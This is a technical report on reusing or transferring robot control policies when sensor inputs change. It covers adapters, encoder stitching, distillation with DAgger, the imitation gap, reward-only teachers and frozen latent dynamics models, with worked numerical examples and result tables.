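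They call the set of such shared features the agent-space. A feature belongs to it if one fixed function of the environment and its current state produces the feature in every task, so it has the same meaning everywhere. If the agent can learn each task from these features alone, and the tasks give rewards in the same way, they are effectively a single task and one policy is enough. If the features are not enough to learn each task but the tasks give rewards in the same way, the agent can learn a value function over the shared features and use it as a starting point in the next task. If the rewards differ, the old value function does not apply to the new task, but the agent can still reuse skills it learned from the shared features.

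This suggests that engineers should define a policy's inputs by what they mean, not by which device supplies them. If they specify "distance error in metres", the maker of a new lidar or camera has to deliver that number, and the adapter becomes part of the device's driver. This only works if somebody chooses the shared features well in advance. Konidaris and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to recover the shared features from a task's own description, or the description from the shared features, because people design the two for different purposes.

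### Fitting the translation to data

If nobody can write the conversion down, engineers can run the old and new sensors together for a while and learn it from the paired readings. Hou and colleagues developed this approach for sensors in a nature reserve, where staff install new devices shortly before the old batteries run out. The overlap is short because running both sets uses up sensor life. With so little data, they consider it unrealistic to learn a complicated conversion, so they fit a linear one by least squares:

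M = (Σ x_new x_newᵀ)⁻¹ (Σ x_new x_oldᵀ)

The sums run over the readings in the overlap, and the recovered old observation is Mᵀx_new. For a single input, the formula divides the sum of the products x_new × x_old by the sum of the squares of x_new. Suppose a new rangefinder reports distance errors of 40, 20 and −10 centimetres while the old one reports 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1 metres. Then

M = (16 + 4 + 1) / (1,600 + 400 + 100) = 21 / 2,100 = 0.01

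The formula recovers the conversion from centimetres to metres. It fails if the data recorded while both sets of sensors run has too little variety. For example, if two new inputs always rise and fall together, the matrix has no inverse, and it's impossible to tell from the data how much each input contributes.

A purely linear conversion also can't add a constant. Suppose the new sensor reports the whole gap, so the three readings are 140, 120 and 90 centimetres. The correct conversion is to multiply by 0.01 and subtract 1. Without a constant, least squares gives M ≈ 0.0017, so at the correct distance of 100 centimetres the policy receives an error of 0.17 metres. The recovered error stays positive however close the robot gets, so the robot keeps driving forward until it hits the person. Adding an input that always equals 1 solves the problem.

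After the old sensors disappear, Hou and colleagues run two models side by side. One is the old model, which receives the recovered inputs. The other is a new model that learns directly from the new inputs. The new model is poor at first because it has seen little data, while the old one may get worse as errors in the recovered inputs accumulate. The final prediction is a weighted average of the two, and after each round a model's weight changes according to its loss ℓ:

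new weight ∝ old weight × e^(−ηℓ)

The constant η depends on T, the number of rounds after the switch, and is about 0.024 when T = 10,000. At that value, a model whose loss is 0.1 lower than another's in every round has about ten times the other's weight after 1,000 rounds.

Hou and colleagues prove a guarantee for this average, provided the loss is convex and lies between 0 and 1:

total loss ≤ min(loss of the old model, loss of the new model) + √((T/2) ln 2)

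Over 10,000 rounds the last term is about 59, or 0.006 per round. The combination is therefore almost as good as the better model, and nobody has to know in advance which one that is. Over 100 rounds the extra loss can reach 0.059 per round, so the guarantee is weak just after the switch. It is also only relative to the better model, which may itself be poor.

A second version picks one model at random each round and is more likely to pick the one with the larger weight. Hou and colleagues give this version a better guarantee for cases where the best model changes over time, as it probably will if the old model is better early on and the new one later.

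The guarantee depends on the setting being supervised learning, where the correct answer arrives after every prediction and the learner can calculate both models' losses. A robot receives a reward only for the action it took, so it can't tell what reward it would have received for the other model's action. Averaging can also be dangerous for a robot, because if one model steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average steers straight into it.

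The fitted conversion works with a frozen policy as long as the paired recordings cover the situations the robot will later meet. If the robot followed only a slow walker during recording, the data contain no high speeds, and the conversion may be wrong when somebody runs. The same recordings could also be used for distillation, in which a new policy learns to copy the old one's actions.

Engineers can easily run the old and new sensors together for a while during a planned upgrade, but not when sensors break down. If sensors fail one by one, as in *Prediction with Unpredictable Feature Evolution*, there is no period when all the old and new sensors work together. Engineers can prepare for such failures while every sensor still works, by fitting a model that estimates the readings of each sensor that might fail from those of the others.

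### Joining encoders and controllers from different runs

Large policies often have an encoder φ, which compresses the observation into a short internal vector, and a controller, which turns that vector into an action. When only the inputs change, replacing just the encoder is difficult because two training runs rarely produce the same internal vectors, even for the same task.

Suppose one encoder represents our robot's situation as (0.4, −0.2), and an encoder from another training run represents it as (0.2, 0.4), which is the same vector rotated by 90 degrees. Each encoder works with its own controller. But if we connect the second encoder to the first controller, the action is tanh(2 × 0.2 + 0.4) ≈ 0.66 instead of 0.54.

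Relative representations describe each situation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference situations, called anchors. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two vectors. Suppose one encoder represents two anchors as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a new situation as (0.4, −0.2). The situation's similarities to the anchors are 0.89 and −0.45. If a second encoder rotates all three vectors by 90 degrees, the anchors become (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the situation becomes (0.2, 0.4), but the similarities stay the same. A controller trained on these similarities can therefore work with either encoder. Policy stitching uses this kind of alignment to join parts of separately trained policies without further training.

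But cosine similarity ignores a vector's length. The vector (0.8, −0.4) has the same similarities as (0.4, −0.2), so our robot's controller would receive the same input whether the person was 40 or 80 centimetres too far away. Engineers can instead use the same least-squares method as above to fit a conversion from one encoder's vectors to the other's. This preserves the length, and it works with ordinary controllers that were never trained on similarities.

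Both methods, like Hou's, need observations of the same situations in both formats. They also need an encoder for the new inputs, and the training run that supplies it usually produces a working controller too, so there is little reason to stitch for a robot with a single task. Stitching is more useful for an owner with many tasks. Four camera arrangements and five tasks make 20 combinations, but five well-chosen training runs could in principle supply every encoder and controller.

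### Adjusting the encoder during use

An encoder can adapt to new inputs without paired observations if it keeps training after deployment. *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment* (Hansen et al., 2020) trains an encoder that feeds both a controller and a second network. The second network learns a task whose labels are already in the data, such as predicting the agent's action from the observations before and after it. After deployment, the agent may receive no reward, but it still has a record of its actions, so it can keep calculating the second network's error and use it to adjust the encoder while the controller stays frozen.

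This helps only as far as the two jobs need the same information. On our robot, the last action can be inferred from the change in closing speed alone, so the second network would still infer every action correctly if the encoder misjudged every distance by 20 centimetres. The robot would then stand in the wrong place, and there would be no error signal to correct the encoder.

The method also requires the layout of the observations to stay fixed. It suits images whose colours, lighting or background have changed, because the encoder still receives an image of the same size. It cannot add an input for a new battery sensor, and if a lidar replaces the camera, the old encoder cannot process the new data.

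### What stays the same when only the observations change

These methods all assume that the old controller is still right once it receives the right information. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *AdaRL*, show when that is so. They model an environment with a hidden state s and three sets of numbers that can differ between versions of the environment. One set affects how the state changes, another affects the reward, and the third, θ_o, affects the observation:

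o = g(s, θ_o, noise)

Here, θ_o contains the adjustable settings of the observation function E. The method traces which quantities influence which others. A quantity matters for choosing actions only if it affects the reward, directly or through later states. θ_o affects neither the reward nor the next state, so the best policy over the hidden state stays the same if only the observation function changes. Huang and colleagues give the example of balancing a pole on a cart, where a change of colour doesn't affect which way the agent should push.

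The agent still has to re-estimate θ_o, because it needs those settings to infer the state from its observations. For our robot after the switch to centimetres, θ_o would be the factor 100. The robot could find this factor without the old sensors. Full power should change its speed by 0.1 metres per second in a tenth of a second, so if the reading changes by 10, the unit must be centimetres per second.

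Huang and colleagues tested the idea on the cart and pole with noisy camera images. The agents trained at several noise levels and then received 50 samples from a new one. AdaRL used them only to estimate the changed settings and did not train its policy further. The scores are averages over 30 trials:

| Method | New noise level within the training range | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained entirely at the new noise level | 8,641 | 4,465 |
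| AdaRL | 7,817 | 3,641 |
| Best competing transfer method | 6,927 | 3,299 |
| AdaRL without its map of influences | 5,541 | 2,019 |
| One fixed model trained on all the earlier levels | 942 | 1,003 |

Scores varied widely between trials, with a standard deviation of about 3,000 for AdaRL within the training range, but AdaRL's lead over the other transfer methods was statistically significant. The bottom row fits the theory well. The best action in each state was the same at every noise level, but a fixed model scored far lower than one that first estimated what had changed.

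The result applies only to the best policy for an agent that knows the state. An agent with a very noisy camera is uncertain about the state and may do better to act cautiously, which a policy for known states would not do. AdaRL draws one probable state from its estimate and acts as if that state were certain.

Whether something counts as a change in observation also depends on how the model represents the state. Huang and colleagues rotated the screen image in the video game Pong and classified this as a change in the dynamics. By the test at the start of this report, it is purely a change in observation, because the game itself runs as before. But if the learned state tracks positions on the screen, a ball that used to move sideways now moves diagonally, and the policy has to take the angle of rotation into account. A policy that acts on a learned state is therefore unaffected by a new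 camera angle only if the state represents the world rather than the image.

AdaRL also needs training data that includes the relevant kind of variation. It can estimate a new noise level because it was trained on several, but a model trained only on variations in noise has no setting for a different kind of sensor. AdaRL's proof that the map of influences can be recovered from data covers only the case where the agent observes the state directly.

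### Revising policies written as code

An engineer who understands both formats can write an adapter without any data, and a language model that writes code may be able to do the same. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of code writing on policies. They gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, the source code of a simulated environment and had it write an ordinary computer program that chooses the actions. Model usage cost about $1 per task in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, and about $17 per battle in the strategy game StarCraft II.

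These programs depend on the input layout as much as a neural network does. One of the StarCraft programs identifies which battle it is in by the number of values in its observation, then reads each enemy's position from fixed slots.

The researchers then changed the observations and kept the dynamics, actions and rewards the same. In MiniGrid, the agent normally sees a 7 × 7 area from its own point of view. One change reduced this to 5 × 5, which shortens the list of inputs. Another showed the whole grid in fixed map coordinates, which adds information but changes what every position in the list means.

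For each change, the coding agent received the old program, the environment's source code and a description of the new setting, and could revise the program once. It was allowed only to read the code and check its syntax, not to run the environment or try the program on made-up observations.

Across four MiniGrid tasks, the programs succeeded in 100% of attempts before the changes and in 0% to 11.3% after them. One revision raised this to between 98.7% and 100%. Extra information can break a policy that cannot locate it, as happened with the whole-grid view, and the repair needed no new experience.

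The StarCraft results were mixed. The researchers changed each unit's sight radius from 9 to either 15 or 5 but kept the observation format the same. Units beyond the radius did not appear in the inputs. The table gives the percentage of battles won before and after the revision.

| Battle | Radius 9 | Radius 15 | Radius 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 100 | 100 → 100 | 93.3 → 96.3 |
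| 8 Marines against 9 Marines | 85.3 | 97.7 → 71.3 | 4.0 → 1.7 |
| 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots against 3 Stalkers and 6 Zealots | 100 | 100 → 100 | 5.7 → 34.0 |

With a radius of 5, the revision could not restore what the units no longer saw. In the Marines' battle, the remaining inputs were still enough for a good policy, since QMIX, a reinforcement learning method, won 95.3% of those battles with the same radius. Lost information therefore doesn't fully explain the collapse there. The coding agent also failed to find a good policy by reading. With a radius of 15, its revision made a good program worse, which a short trial run would have revealed.

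Zhang and colleagues also moved the Marines' program to battles of other sizes, where the observation has a different length and the old program could not run. One revised version won 94.3% of battles with 10 Marines against 11, but 13.7% with 5 against 6 and none with 27 against 30. These tests changed the task as well as the inputs, so the failures may be due more to tactics than to the format.

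The method needs environment code that the coding agent can read, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such code may be missing or may differ from the real dynamics. The experiments don't show how much of the code a revision needs, because every revision had access to all of it. When the agent wrote programs from scratch for 16 tasks, access to the code raised the score in eight, lowered it in three and made no difference in five. The agent also did worse than established methods at simulated walking, where it had to learn precise movements from recorded data.

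Much of a real robot's observation function has source code, including the sensor drivers and the lines that select, scale and order the readings, even though the floor and the person in front of the robot do not. If a unit changes or the readings are reordered, this code is enough to write a translation. A coding agent could use it to write an adapter for a neural policy as well, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this. If a camera replaces a rangefinder, the code is not enough, because the relation between pixels and distance depends on the lens, the light and the person's clothes, and must be learned from data.

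## Using the old policy to teach a new one

When nobody can write or fit a good translation between the old and new inputs, engineers can train a new policy on the new inputs, using the old policy's actions as targets. This method is called distillation, with the old policy as the teacher and the new one as the student.

Suppose a camera will replace our robot's rangefinder and speed sensor, and for a few weeks the robot carries all three. One training step then goes like this:

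1. The old sensors read (0.4, −0.2), and at the same moment the camera takes an image.
2. The teacher computes its action from the two readings, which is 0.54.
3. The student computes its action from the image. Say it is 0.30.
4. The loss is the squared difference, (0.54 − 0.30)² ≈ 0.058, and the optimiser adjusts the student's weights to reduce it.

If the policies choose among a few discrete actions, both networks output a probability for each action. The usual loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p_teacher × ln(p_teacher / p_student) over all actions, which is zero when the probabilities match. If the teacher drives forward with probability 0.8 and brakes with probability 0.2, and the student gives each action 0.5, the divergence is 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4 ≈ 0.19.

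An adapter would have to recover both the distance and the speed from the image, while the student only has to learn which action to take. The student can also have any architecture, because it inherits no weights. But it starts untrained, and copying alone rarely makes it better than its teacher. If the student also receives the battery level, copying the teacher won't teach it to use this new input, so it needs further training with rewards.

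### Where the paired observations come from

Distillation needs both the old and the new observation of the same state. A simulator can easily supply them because it holds the full state s and can compute both E_old(s) and E_new(s).

Logs from the real robot are enough to teach the new policy if engineers can calculate the new observations from the recorded readings, as they can when inputs change order or units, or when one is removed. If a sensor is new, they have to run the old and new sensors together for a while, as they would to fit an adapter, or use a simulator if the old sensor has already broken.

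The two observations also have to match in time. If the robot approaches a person at 2 metres per second and each image is a tenth of a second older than the rangefinder reading, the student's image shows the person 20 centimetres further away than the teacher's reading does.

### Letting the student drive

A student that learns only from recordings of the teacher is prone to compounding errors. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") to address this. The teacher acts first, and the student learns from the recording. Then the student acts, while the teacher receives observations in the old format and computes what it would have done in each situation. Engineers add these labelled situations to the data, retrain the student on all of it, and repeat.

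Our robot settles one metre from the person whenever the teacher drives, so the recordings may contain no images of a person 30 centimetres away. A student that overshoots will produce such images. If the robot is at rest at that distance, the teacher's label is tanh(2 × (−0.7)) ≈ −0.89, and the student learns to back away.

Ross and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds and data, at least one of the students satisfies

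J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε + a constant

Apart from the constant, this is the earlier bound for recoverable mistakes, in which u limits how much harm one wrong action can do. But ε is now the average error of the best policy the student's network can represent, measured over the situations the students reached. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes and the student's inputs allow a small ε.

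In the racing game Super Tux Kart, the student learned to steer from small images of the track by copying a person's driving. More recordings of that driving didn't make the student fall off the track less often, because the laps were so similar. With DAgger and one new lap per round, the student stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

In the Super Mario Bros. test, the teacher and student received different inputs. The teacher was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, while the student received 27,152 yes-or-no features, mostly describing the screen. A student that learned only from the teacher's play often got stuck against obstacles, because the teacher always jumped well before reaching them. Students trained with DAgger learned to free themselves and travelled an average distance of about 3,000 per stage, out of roughly 4,250.

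DAgger can't run on old logs, because they don't contain the student's mistakes. It needs a simulator, or a robot that carries both sets of sensors while a partly trained policy controls it. Ross and colleagues let the teacher take some of the steps in early rounds, which slightly improved the Mario results, from 2,980 to 3,030. Doing this on a physical robot would also reduce early accidents, but not eliminate them.

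### The Rubik's Cube hand and a humanoid robot

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI project that trained one policy in simulation for several months, collecting about 13,000 years of experience. Restarting training after each design change would have set the project back by weeks or months.

The network's design was the main way of handling changed inputs. Each type of observation, such as the fingertip positions, passes through its own first layer, which turns it into 512 numbers, and the network adds the results together. A new type of input therefore needs only a new first layer, much as in network surgery.

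To change the architecture, such as by adding a second recurrent layer, Akkaya and colleagues used a form of DAgger to train a new policy (the student) to imitate the old one (the teacher). The student controlled the simulated hand, and the loss combined the KL divergence between the two policies' actions with the squared difference between the two critics' predictions. Because the student also copied the critic, training with rewards could resume from sensible value estimates. Akkaya and colleagues write that the new policies started very close to the teacher's level and that this approach produced their best policies. The method required only that the actions stay the same. Since teacher and student each read their own inputs, it also works when an input disappears.

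Robotics teams now often plan a change of inputs from the start. They train a teacher in simulation on privileged inputs, which a real robot couldn't measure, and then distil it into a student that uses the robot's actual sensors. In *VIRAL*, Xue, Ben and colleagues (2025) did this with a humanoid robot that walks between two tables, puts down one object and picks up another. The teacher received the exact positions of the objects and tables and the forces on the fingertips, while the student received camera images and readings from the robot's own body. Training the teacher without images saves computing power, because rendering them makes simulation at least ten times slower.

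During distillation, the teacher controlled half of the simulated robots and the student controlled the other half. When the teacher controlled all of them, the loss fell faster, but the resulting student couldn't correct its own mistakes. Without any training on the real robot, the final student succeeded in 54 of 59 consecutive trials. A human operator with over 1,000 hours of practice succeeded every time, and one with about an hour succeeded in 73% of trials.

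### When the student cannot copy the teacher

Distillation fails if two states look identical to the student but the teacher acts differently in them. Suppose our robot loses its closing-speed sensor and the student receives only the distance error. At an error of 0.4, the teacher's action is 0.54 if the gap is shrinking by 0.2 metres per second and tanh(0.8 + 0.2) ≈ 0.76 if it is widening at that rate. If both cases are equally common, the student learns their average, 0.65, just as an adapter would. This is close to the action produced by a zero in the speed slot, so the robot again swings back and forth unless the student also receives the previous distance reading.

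Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove that this averaging is general. For a student that is otherwise free to represent any policy, the best copy is

π_student(o) = average of π_teacher(s) over all states s that produce observation o

DAgger doesn't help, because the labels still contradict each other. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher*, a 2026 paper about choosing which inputs to collect, makes the related point that no architecture or training method can raise the limit on how often a student agrees with its teacher. If the teacher turns left in 70% of the states that look alike to the student and right in the rest, no student can match more than 70% of those decisions. The paper estimates this limit by grouping similar student observations and checking how often the teacher's actions agree within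 each group. Engineers could do the same with their paired recordings before they train anything.

When a student can't see what its teacher sees, it may learn an average of the teacher's actions, which can be much worse than a cautious policy. Weihs and colleagues give an example with four doors. The first opens with a long code and always gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and their positions change every time. The teacher knows which door gives 2 and always opens it. The student can't know this, so it learns to pick one of the three at random, for an expected reward of (2 − 2 − 2) / 3 ≈ −0.67. It could have had 1 by entering the code, but the teacher never shows it how.

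In *RAIL*, Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026) measured the damage in several simulated tasks. In Corners, only the teacher knows which corner of a grid is the goal. In TunnelVision, the teacher sees every neighbouring cell, while the student sees only the three cells in front of it and has to turn to see the others. CollectHealth is a 3D navigation task. The teachers that the students copied in Corners and TunnelVision succeeded in every attempt.

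| How the student learned | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying recordings of the teacher | 24% | 12% | 28% |
| DAgger | 38% | 15% | 84% |
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 100% | 100% | 78% |
| RAIL | 100% | 100% | 98% |

In the two grid tasks, students did far worse with a perfect teacher than with no teacher. The teacher in TunnelVision doesn't need to turn, so a student can't learn to look around by copying it. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the students the teacher's inputs, all the copying methods matched or came close to the teacher's performance, which is strong evidence that missing information caused the failures.

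RAIL avoids the problem by changing the teacher. It trains two encoders, one for the teacher's inputs and one for the student's, to produce the same internal vector for the same state. The teacher acts only on that vector, so it can't rely on information the student will lack. Rewards train the policy but not the encoders. When Mammadov and colleagues let rewards change the encoders too, information available only to the teacher leaked into the vector, and the student's success rate in Corners fell to 28%.

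*Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) instead lowers the teacher's reward for actions the student can't match. In Mammadov and colleagues' tests, this raised the student's success in TunnelVision to 74% but made the teachers somewhat worse at their own tasks. Neither method can help a policy already in service, because both have to account for the student's inputs while training the teacher. They would suit a company that knows at training time which sensors its cheaper model will lack.

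### Correcting a teacher that cannot change

If the old policy is fixed, the student has to use rewards to learn behaviour that the old policy lacks. In *Opening the Sim-to-Real Door for Humanoid Pixel-to-Action Policy Transfer*, Xue, He and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid robot to open doors. The teacher received the exact position of the handle, so it didn't need to keep the handle in view. After distilling the teacher into a student with DAgger, they continued training the student in simulation, mainly with a reward for success. The student learned to keep the objects it was handling in the centre of the image, which the teacher had never demonstrated. On real doors, it succeeded in 83% of attempts, compared with 80% for expert human operators.

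This order of training works if the student already succeeds sometimes. With the four doors, it is worse than having no teacher, because the student first has to unlearn its habit of opening the other doors and then find the code by chance.

Weihs and colleagues therefore combine the two kinds of training from the beginning:

loss = w × imitation loss + (1 − w) × reinforcement learning loss

The weight w on imitation varies by state. To set it, a second network tries to copy the teacher using only the student's inputs. Where this network succeeds, w is close to 1 and the student mostly imitates the teacher. Where it fails, the student probably lacks information the teacher used, so w is close to 0 and the student learns mostly from rewards. This works with any fixed teacher whose actions are available during training, and it did better than pure imitation, pure reinforcement learning and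 fixed combinations of the two on a range of simulated tasks. Students also learned better policies from teachers whose view was closer to their own. An older policy with poorer sensors may therefore be the better teacher for a robot that is about to lose some of its sensors.

Policy shaping is a simpler way to let a well-equipped robot guide one with fewer sensors. At each step, the program multiplies the teacher's probability for each action by the student's and rescales the products to add up to 1. If a new student gives "forward" and "brake" 0.5 each and the teacher gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the robot follows the teacher's probabilities. If the student later learns from rewards to give braking a probability of 0.9, the products are 0.08 and 0.18, and the robot brakes 69% of the time. The student can outweigh the teacher as it becomes more certain. The robot can never try an action to which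 the teacher gives probability zero, so engineers should keep all the teacher's probabilities above some minimum. The old sensors are needed only during training, for instance in a workshop.

### A teacher that reads only rewards

All of these methods need the old inputs at some point while the student learns. *Reward as Observation* describes a teacher that doesn't. Its only inputs are its recent rewards and actions:

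o = (r_t, a_t), (r_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), …

If the task, actions and rewards stay the same, so do these inputs, whatever happens to the sensors.

Suppose our robot's reward is minus the size of its distance error. A reward of −0.40 doesn't show whether the robot is too close or too far away. But if it drives forward and the reward rises to −0.38, it was too far away, and if the reward falls to −0.42, it was too close. With more dimensions, the policy has to make several such test movements. Takens' theorem suggests that, under suitable conditions, a history of 2D + 1 readings is enough to recover a state with D dimensions, which would be five readings for our robot's distance and speed. The trained policy uses a recurrent network, so nobody has to choose the history length in advance.

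Training uses ordinary reinforcement learning plus a loss that pulls the policy's actions towards those of an expert with normal observations. A company's existing policy could serve as that expert if training happens while the policy's inputs are still available. The expert's guidance helped most in a car-racing task, where leaving the track ends the attempt and cuts off the rewards.

The reward-based policy reached 95% of the performance of a policy with full state information when moving a point to a target, 66% when balancing a pole on a cart, and 70% in car racing. A further test varied the number of dimensions in which the point could move, with a fixed length of history. The scores are percentages of the maximum reward:

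| Dimensions | Full state | Rewards and actions only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8 | 98.7 |
| 2 | 99.6 | 97.1 |
| 3 | 99.5 | 95.9 |
| 4 | 99.3 | 88.1 |
| 5 | 99.1 | 86.0 |
| 6 | 99.1 | 57.2 |

Six dimensions is very few for a robot. The humanoids above have dozens of joints, so this kind of policy would probably fail on them.

*Reward as Observation* also gives a bound on the loss in return, Lε / (1 − γ), where ε is the largest error in reconstructing the state from the history and L limits how quickly the best possible return changes between neighbouring states. With L = 1, ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 5. The proof seems to need a stronger assumption, because it treats a small error about the state as a small loss of return. A robot that misjudges its position by a centimetre might step off a ledge.

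The reward must also be dense, meaning that it changes informatively at almost every step. A reward given only at the goal provides no feedback along the way. Car racing's original reward was too sparse, so the researchers replaced it with one that depends on the car's distance from the next waypoint and its direction.

### Teaching a new policy from rewards

Changing the colours of the images made almost no difference to the reward-based policy, since it doesn't receive them. The racing policy also worked without retraining when the view changed from a flat map to a 3D scene, and when it steered a simulated mobile robot through scans of two real buildings.

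In the 3D racing game, *Reward as Observation* then used this policy as a DAgger teacher. The student drove from camera images, while the teacher labelled the situations the student reached. The student came close to optimal performance within 70,000 steps, much faster than a network that learned from scratch. It needed the reward only during training and could then drive from images alone.

Surprisingly, a teacher with 70% of the full-state score produced a nearly optimal student. Averaging may have helped. The teacher sometimes leaves the centre of the track to find out where it is. If it goes left in some cases and right in others, a student that sees similar images in both will learn to drive straight.

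The main practical difficulty is measuring the reward after the old sensors are gone. For the mobile robot, the program calculated the reward from the robot's position and direction relative to a recorded path. A real robot would need a localisation system for this, and engineers could often give the position from that system directly to an ordinary policy.

The alternative is to estimate the reward from the new inputs, using what is in effect an adapter with a single output. In the pole-balancing task, the researchers trained one network to estimate the reward from images and another to estimate the full five-dimensional state, each with 100,000 samples. With estimated rewards, the reward-based policy's score fell from 836 to 736. With estimated states, the ordinary policy's score fell from 915 to 189, about the same as random actions. Estimating one number was evidently much easier than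 estimating five. But someone still has to supply the correct rewards for those samples, and all the tests were in simulation. On our robot, the person measuring the reward with a tape measure could just as easily record the distance.

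## Reusing a learned model of the dynamics with new inputs

Like rewards, the environment's dynamics stay the same when sensors change. If our robot drives forward at half power, the distance to the person shrinks at the same rate whether a rangefinder or a camera measures it. An agent can learn these dynamics with its old sensors and keep using that knowledge after the sensors change.

Sun and colleagues turned this idea into a transfer method. The agent learns a latent dynamics model, which predicts what happens next from the encoder's internal vector instead of from the raw inputs. In the new task, a new encoder learns to produce vectors that fit the same model. The method is meant for cases where nobody knows how the new inputs relate to the old ones, the change may be as large as from a few numbers to an image, and the old sensors are permanently gone. Without paired observations, engineers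 can't fit an adapter or have the old policy label new situations. The method speeds up learning, but the new agent still needs practice and rewards before it has a working policy.

### Training in the old task and in the new one

Let φ be the encoder, P the transition model and R the reward model. P predicts the next internal vector from the current one and the action, and R predicts the reward. For N recorded steps, where o′ is the observation that followed o, the two losses are

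L_P = (1/N) Σ (P(φ(oᵢ), aᵢ) − φ(oᵢ′))²

L_R = (1/N) Σ (R(φ(oᵢ), aᵢ) − rᵢ)²

In the old task, each round of training goes like this:

1. The agent encodes its observation, acts, and stores the observation, action, reward and next observation in a replay buffer.
2. The program draws a batch of past steps and adjusts P and R to reduce both losses. For this it uses a slightly outdated copy of the encoder, because the current one changes at every round and would give the models a moving target.
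3. It adjusts the encoder and the policy to reduce the total loss, L_base + λ(L_P + L_R).
4. Every so often, it updates the copy of the encoder.

L_base is the loss of the reinforcement learning algorithm the engineers already use, and λ sets how much weight the predictions get. In the new task, the encoder and the policy start untrained, while P and R come from the old task and stay frozen. Only the first and third steps remain. After training, the robot uses only its encoder and policy, whereas most methods that learn a dynamics model use that model to plan.

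Our robot shows how frozen models can train an encoder. Suppose the old encoder passes the readings on unchanged, so the internal vector z is (0.4, −0.2). In a tenth of a second, the distance error changes by 0.1 times the closing speed, and the closing speed changes by −0.1 times the action. The reward is minus the size of the distance error. Correct models are then

P(z, a) = (z₁ + 0.1z₂, z₂ − 0.1a) and R(z, a) = −|z₁|

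Now the readings switch to centimetres. The new encoder multiplies them by a number k, which starts at 0.02, so (40, −20) becomes (0.8, −0.4). With an action of 0.54, P predicts (0.76, −0.454). The next sensor reading is (38, −25.4), which the encoder turns into (0.76, −0.508), so the squared transition error is 0.054² ≈ 0.003. R predicts a reward of −0.8, but the robot received −0.4, so the squared reward error is 0.16. Both errors are zero at k = 0.01, which converts centimetres to metres, so training moves k towards that value without anyone specifying the new unit.

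An encoder could also make prediction trivial by mapping every observation to the same vector. In the old task, the reward loss and L_base discourage this. The reward loss doesn't have this effect in CartPole, the standard pole-balancing task, because every step before the pole falls earns the same reward of 1. In the new task, freezing P adds some protection, because a constant vector has zero transition error only if P maps it to itself for every action.

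Sun and colleagues keep P and R linear so that the encoder has to learn anything nonlinear. The −|z₁| above is not linear, so their encoder would have to output the size of the distance error as a separate number. For discrete actions, they train one linear model per action. For continuous actions, they encode the action as a vector with as many entries as z and multiply the two element by element. They also scale every internal vector to length 1, since the new encoder might otherwise start at a very different scale from the old one. With only two numbers, this scaling would erase how far away the person is, as cosine similarity did when stitching encoders, so the encoder needs extra dimensions to keep that information.

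### What the theory guarantees

Sun and colleagues call an encoder sufficient for learning a task if φ(o) determines the expected return of each action, for every deterministic policy that acts on φ(o) alone. A sufficient encoder can drop the battery level if the battery never affects a future reward, but it must keep the closing speed, because a robot rushing towards the person and one backing away can have the same distance error and very different returns.

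Nobody can check this definition directly because it covers a huge number of policies. Accurate predictions are easier to check, and in a deterministic environment, perfect predictions are enough to satisfy the definition. The proof compares the real process with the predicted one. Both start from the same vector, so a policy that acts on the vector takes the same action in both. P then gives the correct next vector and R the correct reward, and the same holds at every later step. The return therefore depends only on the first vector and action.

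For imperfect predictions there is an error bound, Theorem 7. Let ε_R be the largest error in the predicted reward, ε_P the largest error in the predicted vector, and K a limit on how quickly the return changes between nearby vectors. The bound applies to approximate policy iteration, which alternates between estimating a policy's returns and improving the policy. In the long run, the gap between the best possible return and the return of the learned policy is at most

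2γ² / (1 − γ)³ × (ε_R + γKε_P)

Prediction errors add up over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which accounts for one of the three factors of 1 − γ in the denominator. The other two come from an older result on how errors in estimated returns make policies worse.

With γ = 0.9, a reward error of 0.01 and perfect transitions, the bound is

2 × 0.81 / 0.001 × 0.01 = 16.2

If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, no return can exceed 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Even the worst policy is therefore within 10 of the best one, so a bound of 16.2 doesn't exclude any policy. To rule out the worst case, ε_R has to be below about 0.006, and to guarantee a return within 1 of the best, it has to be below about 0.0006. With γ = 0.99, which is more common, the limit of 0.006 falls to about 0.00005.

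The bound also uses the largest errors over all observations and actions, while L_P and L_R are averages over recorded steps. A model can have a tiny average loss and still be badly wrong when the person is 10 centimetres away, if the recordings contain few such moments. The theorem gives a reason to reduce the prediction errors, but it doesn't explain the size of any gain in the experiments.

Theorem 8 concerns the frozen models. Suppose a function f turns each new observation into an old one, and that the dynamics and rewards agree under this translation. Then the encoder

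φ_new(o) = φ_old(f(o))

fits the frozen models exactly, provided that φ_old did and that the environment is deterministic. In the centimetre example, f divides by 100. The theorem thus shows that at least one encoder can satisfy the old models.

The same reasoning also supports reusing the later layers of the old policy. An encoder that fits P and R exactly gives the agent the same internal process as before, in which the same actions are best. These layers should then work as long as the new encoder produces vectors that the old policy encountered in training. Sun and colleagues train the policy from scratch, and they don't report a version that transfers both the dynamics models and these layers.

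### Where the assumption fails

The function f is an exact input adapter. The method doesn't require knowing f, but f must still exist, so the loss of information that limits adapters also limits this method.

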